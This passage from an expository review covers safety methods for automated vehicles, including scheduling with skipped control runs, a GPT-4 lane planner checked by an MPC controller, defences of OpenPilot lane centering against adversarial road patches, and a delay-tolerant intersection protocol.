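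The system starts in a backup configuration, which engineers design and verify in advance. This configuration skips no runs, meets every deadline and keeps each controlled part of the system in an invariant set. The adapter then searches for a configuration that meets the goal for one "busy window", a period when the processor is never idle. It starts with no skipped runs and simulates the schedule using worst-case execution times. If a run would miss its deadline, the adapter skips an earlier run that is delaying it, and repeats this until every run meets its deadline or there are no more runs it may skip. It can also lower the priority of a task that is causing the delay.

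The adapter determines how many runs a control task can skip by using a family of sets that extends X′. The set X(m, K) contains the states from which the controller can skip any m of its next K steps while the plant's state stays in the invariant set. X(1, 1) is X′. For the example plant, the adapter can skip one step from any state within ±0.75, two in a row from within ±0.54 and three in a row from within ±0.37. Engineers compute these sets in advance, so on the road the adapter only looks up which ones contain the current state. Tasks whose state the adapter doesn't track keep a fixed (m, K) constraint.

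A new configuration must also leave the system ready to return to the backup at the end of the window, with no work left over and each control task's state in the backup's invariant set. If the search fails, the system runs the backup and tries again later. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the search succeeding, just as it doesn't depend on the skipping rule in the 2020 method.

Wang and colleagues tested the adapter on a simulated robot car that follows another vehicle while holding a robotic arm steady and pointing a camera. The three control tasks shared one processor core with seven other tasks, which used 72.7% of its capacity. Each of the 168 possible goals was a combination of periods for the three control tasks. Two fixed scheduling methods that allow missed or skipped runs could meet only 11 of the goals between them. In the worst-case analysis by SAW, the tool from the previous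 section, the cruise and arm controllers could not safely skip any step. They could safely skip steps when the state was taken into account, and the adapter met its goals almost 100% of the time when the cruise controller's target period was 400 milliseconds or more.

A second test used Webots, a robot simulator with its own physics engine, and compared the adapter with a version that could change periods and priorities but not skip runs. With a target period of 50 milliseconds for the arm, running every task in full would have needed 126% of the processor's capacity. The adapter met the goal 96.7% of the time, compared with 5.58% for the version without skipping. At 20 milliseconds, the demand rose to 153% and the adapter met the goal only 8.06% of the time. All the controllers stayed safe throughout.

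The benefit of skipping is less clear when the disturbance exceeds its assumed bound. With disturbances up to 1.5 times the bound, at least one controller was unsafe 31.6% of the time in the backup configuration. For one demanding goal, skipping cut the unsafe time from 28.3% to 10.7%. But when Wang and colleagues chose the best goal for each method, the unsafe time was 10.6% with skipping and 11.4% without. Most of the improvement over the backup configuration came from choosing suitable periods, and skipping made more of those periods achievable.

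The adapter took 1.1 milliseconds per run on average and at most 40 milliseconds, and used 0.14% of the processor's time. These figures come from a 3.6 GHz Intel Xeon, which is much faster than the limited processors the method is meant for.

### A language model behind a safety check

An adapter can be safe even with a bad skipping rule because a separate component checks its choices. *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023, with Zhu as last-listed author) applies the same principle to a planner that nobody can verify. OpenAI's GPT-4 reads a text description of the traffic and chooses a lane, and an MPC controller searches for a path that follows this choice without hitting another car. If the controller finds one, the car follows it. If not, the system tells GPT-4 that its choice was unsafe, and GPT-4 chooses again. If no choice works,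 the car stays in its lane and brakes.

In five simulated highway runs of 300 steps each, the car had no collisions and averaged 34.3 metres per second. *DriveLikeAHuman*, an earlier language-model driver with only a simple safety rule, collided in four of its five runs. A second version of the system guided GPT-4 through the stages of a lane change and had it classify nearby drivers as cooperative or aggressive. This version completed all 17 lane changes without a collision, while *DriveLikeAHuman* collided in 47.1% of its attempts. Without the braking fallback, the second version collided in 23.1% of its attempts, so much of its safety came from the layer beneath the language model.

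This check is weaker than an invariant set because a path that is safe for the next few steps does not guarantee that another safe path will exist afterward. Wang and colleagues also assume that the predicted ranges of other cars' positions always contain the true positions, and their braking fallback does not account for the car behind. The design resembles Simplex, but its trusted part has no proof of safety.

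It was also slow, taking an average of 1.7 seconds per decision, during which a car at 34.3 metres per second travels 58 metres. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this delay is unrealistic for real driving. *LLM4AD* (2024), a review of language models in autonomous driving, lists both delay and hallucination, the confident production of false information, as safety risks. A safety check can reject a lane choice based on a hallucination but cannot reduce the delay.

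*A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) cited the design within a year, alongside other language-model planners. Zhu's later work on SENTINEL tests such planners rather than shielding them, but it found that safety dropped between planning and execution, which supports using a shield.

### What the guarantees depend on

The invariant sets are only as accurate as the model used to compute them. The skipping method and the robot-car study use linear models, and the method for several controllers needs a polynomial one. In the Webots test, Wang and colleagues treated model errors as extra disturbance. This keeps the proof valid if the disturbance bound is large enough, but a larger bound allows skipping in fewer states. Raising the example plant's bound from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks X′ from ±0.75 to ±0.67. Above 0.5, the plant has no invariant set within its safe range,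 so the method cannot guarantee safety.

Real disturbances may also exceed the bound. When Wang and colleagues doubled the disturbance in their oscillator and cruise control tests, the adapter still kept every run safe because the computed sets were conservative. At four times the bound, the adapter failed in some runs, though less often than the single controllers.

Computing the sets is the main obstacle to using these methods on a whole car. It is done before the car drives, but it took two hours for one controller of the two-variable oscillator, and the time rises steeply with each added variable. Wang and colleagues name this as the main limit of their approach, along with the difficulty of approximating networks that have many inputs. The robot-car study avoided both problems by using linear controllers and treating the cruise, arm and camera systems separately.

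Finally, the adapter needs an accurate measurement of the system's state. If the example plant is at 0.8 but its sensor reads 0.7, the adapter will permit a skip that could take the state to 1.06. A designer who knows that readings are never wrong by more than 0.05 can allow skips only when the reading is within ±0.70. That margin protects against ordinary sensor noise, but not against an attacker who can make the reading wrong by any amount.

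## Handling attacked camera images and late or lost messages

A designer can allow a fixed margin for ordinary sensor noise, but it is much harder to bound the error in a tampered camera image or the delay of a radio message that may never arrive. Zhu and his co-authors accept that images and messages will sometimes go wrong, and design the rest of the vehicle to limit the harm.

### The limits of a more robust network

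The obvious remedy for attacked images is a perception network that cannot be fooled. Some tools can prove a limited version of this, that the network still labels a given image correctly when each pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. For each of the network's output scores, the tool computes a range guaranteed to contain that score for every such altered image. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is "locally robust" at that image.

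Chen and colleagues describe two of their own methods of this kind. LayR tightens the ranges layer by layer. The other encodes two copies of the network side by side, one with a normal input and one with a disturbed input, and bounds the change in output over all possible inputs. A bound over all inputs is useful for a car because nobody knows in advance which images its camera will record. But exact methods can't handle large networks, and approximate ones get worse as networks get deeper. A proof about small changes to every pixel also doesn't cover an attacker who changes one part of the scene a lot.

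### Lane centering under attack

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed how the car responds to the perception error instead of correcting the error itself. They worked on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep a car centered in its lane. Its neural network outputs the two lane lines, a predicted path based partly on earlier frames, and confidence scores. The planner averages the lines and the path, weighted by confidence, and a model predictive controller computes the steering.

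The attacker places a patch on the road that looks like dirt to a human driver but misleads the network. The patch can make the car leave its lane within a second, which on a highway means moving more than 0.735 metres sideways.

As the car approaches the patch, the network's confidence in the lane lines drops, so the planner gives more weight to the predicted path. This rule is sensible when the paint is worn, but here the predicted path bends too, and following it takes the car out of its lane. The "horizontal" view of safety is meant to find this kind of failure, which requires both the wrong perception and the planner's reaction to it.

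A drop in confidence is a good alarm, but it doesn't measure how wrong the lane lines are. For that, Jiao and colleagues estimate two kinds of uncertainty at each of 192 points along the lines. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the image, and the network learns to output it as a variance beside each predicted position. Model uncertainty comes from scenes unlike the training data. To estimate it, the system runs the network T = 20 times, randomly switching off about a fifth of the units in certain layers each time, and measures how far the predicted positions μ_t spread around their average μ̄:

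σ²_model = (1/T) Σ (μ_t − μ̄)²

σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data

When confidence falls below a threshold, the planner moves each lane line inwards by σ_total. If the network puts the left line 1.8 metres from the car's centre with a σ_total of 0.3, the planner uses 1.5 metres. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two shifted lines converge ahead of the car and enclose a triangle of road. The planner combines them into one path, giving more weight to the line with less total uncertainty, and blends this with OpenPilot's usual path according to the confidence c:

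desired path = (1 − c) × path from shifted lines + c × OpenPilot path

At a confidence of 0.2, the shifted lines contribute 80% of the path. The system also stores the last seven perception outputs, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident one. Even the oldest output is still useful because it describes about 100 metres of road, and a car at 20 metres per second moves only 7 metres in that time.

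The controller also uses the estimate. Its cost function penalises steering close to the shifted lines instead of the original ones. When confidence is low, the car also brakes towards a minimum speed, so it travels less far on a wrong steering command.

### What the OpenPilot tests covered

The first test used recorded images of a straight four-lane highway and a simple motion model to calculate where each steering command would take the car. The patch moved the car running the original OpenPilot more than 1.5 metres sideways, and the defence cut this deviation by about 66.8%. Without an attack, the car stayed in the centre of the lane with both versions. The recordings fixed the car's speed, so this test couldn't show the effect of braking.

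Jiao and colleagues ran the second test on OpenPilot in LGSVL, a driving simulator where the car's movements changed the subsequent camera images. They placed the patch at three distances and varied how many of its pixels the attacker could alter, from 25% to 100%. The original system deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, always enough to leave the lane. With the defence, the deviation fell by 55% to 91%, to between 0.1 and 0.4 metres.

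These are good results against one type of attack, in simulation. Jiao and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs the patch with the defence in mind, although they assume the attacker can study the car's software. Such an attacker would try to shift the lane lines while keeping confidence above the threshold, so that the defence never starts. The stored outputs also help only briefly, and one patch in their earlier experiments was 96 metres long, which a car at 20 metres per second takes almost five seconds to cross.

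There is also no safety proof. Even if the errors followed a normal distribution, the true line would lie inside the shifted one about 16% of the time at any given point, and errors caused by an attacker need not follow that distribution.

The defence also requires a driving system with separate modules. It needs lane lines with a variance at each point, a confidence score, a planner that can replace one path with another, and a controller that takes lane boundaries as input. An end-to-end driving model, in which a single network turns camera images into a trajectory or steering commands, need not provide any of these. Engineers could still run such a model several times with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and slow the car when the trajectories disagree. They could not shift the lane lines inwards unless the model or a separate network also detected them. The full method therefore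 applies to the end-to-end models of 2025 and 2026 only where developers have kept such outputs and let them affect the steering. OpenPilot's nearest equivalent to an end-to-end output is its predicted path, which comes straight from the network, and this path led the car off course.

### A second source of information, and a second target

V2X messages can give a car information that doesn't come from its own camera. In *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*, an invited paper for the 2023 Design Automation Conference, Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that a roadside unit could transmit the colour of a traffic light or the content of a sign, so fooling the car's sign detector would achieve little. Roadside cameras could check whether a pedestrian is really there, and nearby vehicles could compare satellite signals to expose a false position. Such messages can also help when nobody has attacked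 the sensors, as in the Tempe collision.

The studies that Zhu and colleagues cite show how the same messages can do harm. One found that when traffic signals plan their phases from the positions and speeds that vehicles broadcast, a single attacker sending false messages could make traffic significantly worse than with no connectivity at all. Another found message delays of several hundred milliseconds in dense traffic. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 9 metres in 300 milliseconds. A third study examined platoons, lines of cars that use radio messages to follow each other closely. Above a certain delay, there is no guarantee that a small speed change at the front will not grow as it passes down the line.

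Liu and colleagues note that a roadside camera is easier to attack than a car's camera because it doesn't move, and that one successful attack can mislead every vehicle that receives its data. They propose dividing the work into three layers. Cloud servers would train large models and run slow safety analyses, roadside units would coordinate local traffic and watch for attacks, and each vehicle would remain responsible for avoiding collisions when the other two layers were unavailable. They also describe early work on rating the credibility of senders, partly by checking messages against what vehicles' own sensors detect. The complete framework is a plan without experiments of its own, but it is right to require that a car stay safe when it loses its connection, even if the car is delayed.

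### An intersection that works when messages fail

Zheng, Lin and colleagues, in *Design and Analysis of Delay-Tolerant Intelligent Intersection Management*, had already built a protocol on that principle in 2019. A roadside computer, the intersection manager, replaces the traffic lights, and every vehicle drives itself and has a radio. A crossing goes like this:

1. A vehicle that comes within range sends a request with its route, its estimated arrival time and whether it is first in its lane. It repeats the request at a fixed interval, the resending timeout, until it receives a grant.
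2. The manager keeps the latest request from each vehicle. At regular intervals, it selects the first-in-lane vehicle with the earliest arrival time and compares its route with those of the vehicles that already have a grant. If the routes cross, it waits for the next round.
3. If they don't cross, the manager sends a grant to that vehicle and to those queued behind it for the same exit lane. It then looks for other lanes it can release at the same time.
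4. Each grant contains a time window, and a vehicle may enter only within it. A vehicle that can't make the window stops at the line and asks again. It can also send a cancellation, so that the manager can let others go sooner.

The window opens when the manager sends the grant. It closes at

T_H = t_arrive + D_max + n × g

Here t_arrive is the front vehicle's estimated arrival time (or the current time, if that is later), D_max is the longest possible message delay, n is the number of vehicles in the group, and g is the time each needs to cross. If the front vehicle is due at second 102, the longest delay is 4.1 seconds, and three vehicles need 3 seconds each, the window closes at second 115.1.

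If a request gets lost, no grant arrives, so the vehicle stops at the line and sends another. If the grant gets lost, the vehicle also waits, and the manager releases the intersection once the window closes. A grant that arrives after second 115.1 has no effect because its window has closed. A lost cancellation only makes the manager wait longer. The manager uses roadside sensors, not messages, to detect when vehicles enter and leave.

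Zheng and colleagues adopted these rules after finding that a simpler extension of their earlier single-lane protocol could leave a vehicle waiting forever. In that version, a vehicle accepted a grant only if it answered the vehicle's latest request. Suppose the vehicle resends its request every second, the manager sends grants every second, and messages take 0.1 seconds. Each grant can then arrive just after the vehicle has sent a newer request, so the vehicle rejects it. The final protocol lets a vehicle use any grant for the current crossing whose window is still open.

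Requests no longer expire either. In the simpler version, when three cars were queued, the middle car's request could expire while the manager served another direction. The manager would then send grants to the first and third cars, but the third would be stuck behind the second and unable to use its window.

### What the protocol guarantees

Zheng and colleagues prove three properties. The first is safety, meaning that vehicles with crossing routes are never in the intersection together. This holds because the manager never lets two such vehicles hold grants at once, and no vehicle enters without a grant. The proof doesn't use the delay bound, so a very late message can't cause a conflict as long as the vehicles' clocks agree with the manager's.

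Freedom from deadlock means that no group of vehicles can end up waiting for one another in a circle. A vehicle further back in a lane gets a grant only together with the first vehicle in that lane, and first vehicles whose routes cross never hold grants at the same time, so no two vehicles can wait for each other. The manager can't get stuck waiting for a reply because each window closes by itself.

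Liveness means that every vehicle that sends requests eventually crosses. It requires a known upper bound on message delay, including the time for resending, and a manager that eventually serves every lane. If a jammer blocks the radio indefinitely, message delay has no bound, and vehicles wait safely at the line for as long as the jamming lasts. The proof also does not cover full exit lanes. A vehicle must wait if its exit lane is full, so a ring of full roads in a network of intersections could in principle deadlock, although Zheng and colleagues saw no deadlock in their simulations.

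They compared the protocol with three kinds of smart traffic light in the SUMO simulator, on a network of nine intersections with 1,200 vehicles. The lights favoured movements with long queues before the intersection and short ones after it, and each light used its best switching period. Traffic is given in vehicles per second at each entrance, first for north–south and then for east–west.

| Traffic | Average travel time, best smart light | Average travel time, protocol | Reduction |
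|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 71.0 s | 61.4 s | 14% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 122.1 s | 91.2 s | 25% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 150.8 s | 121.7 s | 19% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 160.2 s | 145.9 s | 9% |

The advantage was smallest in the heaviest traffic, where every direction was busy. More importantly, this comparison had no message delays. A separate test added random delays averaging up to 2 seconds, and travel times rose little when the average delay was at most 0.5 seconds. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the protocol should beat smart lights in normal conditions, which is reasonable, but they did not compare the two with delays. The delay test also capped delays at 4.1 seconds, the bound given to the manager, so it did not cover delays that exceed the bound.

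*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, 2024) treats the problem more generally, without assuming a particular layout or a limit on the number of vehicles. The vehicles run the protocol themselves, and the analysis shows that such protocols can be safe, live and optimal even with faulty behaviour.

### Planning with old information

A vehicle can wait at the line for a message, but once it is turning across oncoming traffic, it may have to act on an old message. *A Safety-Guaranteed Framework for Neural-Network-Based Planners* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case for connected vehicles. The framework embeds any neural network planner, even one with no safety guarantee, in a larger "compound" planner that keeps the whole system safe. The guarantee comes from the part around the network, as with the fallback controllers in the previous section.

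Delay makes this harder because the set of unsafe states grows as the information gets older. Suppose an oncoming car can change its speed by at most 3 metres per second each second. If its last message is half a second old, its position is uncertain by about 0.4 metres either way. After two seconds without a message, the uncertainty is 6 metres either way. A planner that avoids every position the car could have reached will reject many turns that would have been safe.

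Chang and colleagues reduce this caution with an information filter, which improves the car's estimates from imperfect messages, and an "aggressive" method of estimating the unsafe set, which gives the neural planner more room. They report that in simulations of an unprotected left turn, the compound planner can match or exceed the efficiency of the original neural planner while guaranteeing safety.

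Liu and colleagues' paper on edge and cloud computing, which shares two authors with this one, is less positive about the framework, citing it as an example of a design that "must be overly conservative to ensure safety". Both assessments may be right, because a compound planner can do as well as the network inside it and still make the car wait longer than it would with perfect messages.

### Most vehicles have no V2X radio

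One objection to all this work is that few of the vehicles a CAV meets can send it data. When Chen and colleagues published their survey in 2023, the US Department of Transportation had only started to set up test sites for connected vehicles in Florida, New York and Wyoming.

How much this matters depends on the application. The warning that could have helped in Tempe needs one connected car and one roadside unit, and the turning car needs no radio. Zheng and colleagues' protocol, however, needs every vehicle to take part. If a human driver enters without a grant, the safety proof no longer holds, and the manager cannot stop the car. Zheng and colleagues mention an earlier design by Dresner and Stone that uses virtual traffic lights to serve both autonomous and ordinary vehicles.

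Zhu's group has also designed a planner for mixed traffic. *Connectivity Enhanced Safe Neural Network Planner for Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) requires only the car changing lanes to be connected and autonomous. Its neighbours may be connected or not, and driven by a person or a computer. The planner cooperates with the connected ones and adjusts its trajectory according to whether the car has a safe evasion trajectory, a way out of the manoeuvre. In simulations, this improved both efficiency and safety, and performance rose further with more connected, cooperative vehicles. However, the planner assumes perfect communication, and its robustness to imperfect communication was tested only separately, in simulation.

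Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023), who are not part of Zhu's group, designed their analysis of a connected automated vehicle in mixed traffic to account for delays in the vehicles' physical response and in the V2X messages. They used reachability theory to derive charts that let the vehicle check on the road whether a manoeuvre risks a conflict. In simulations based on real highway data, they measured the effects of the delays and found that receiving other vehicles' intentions helps.
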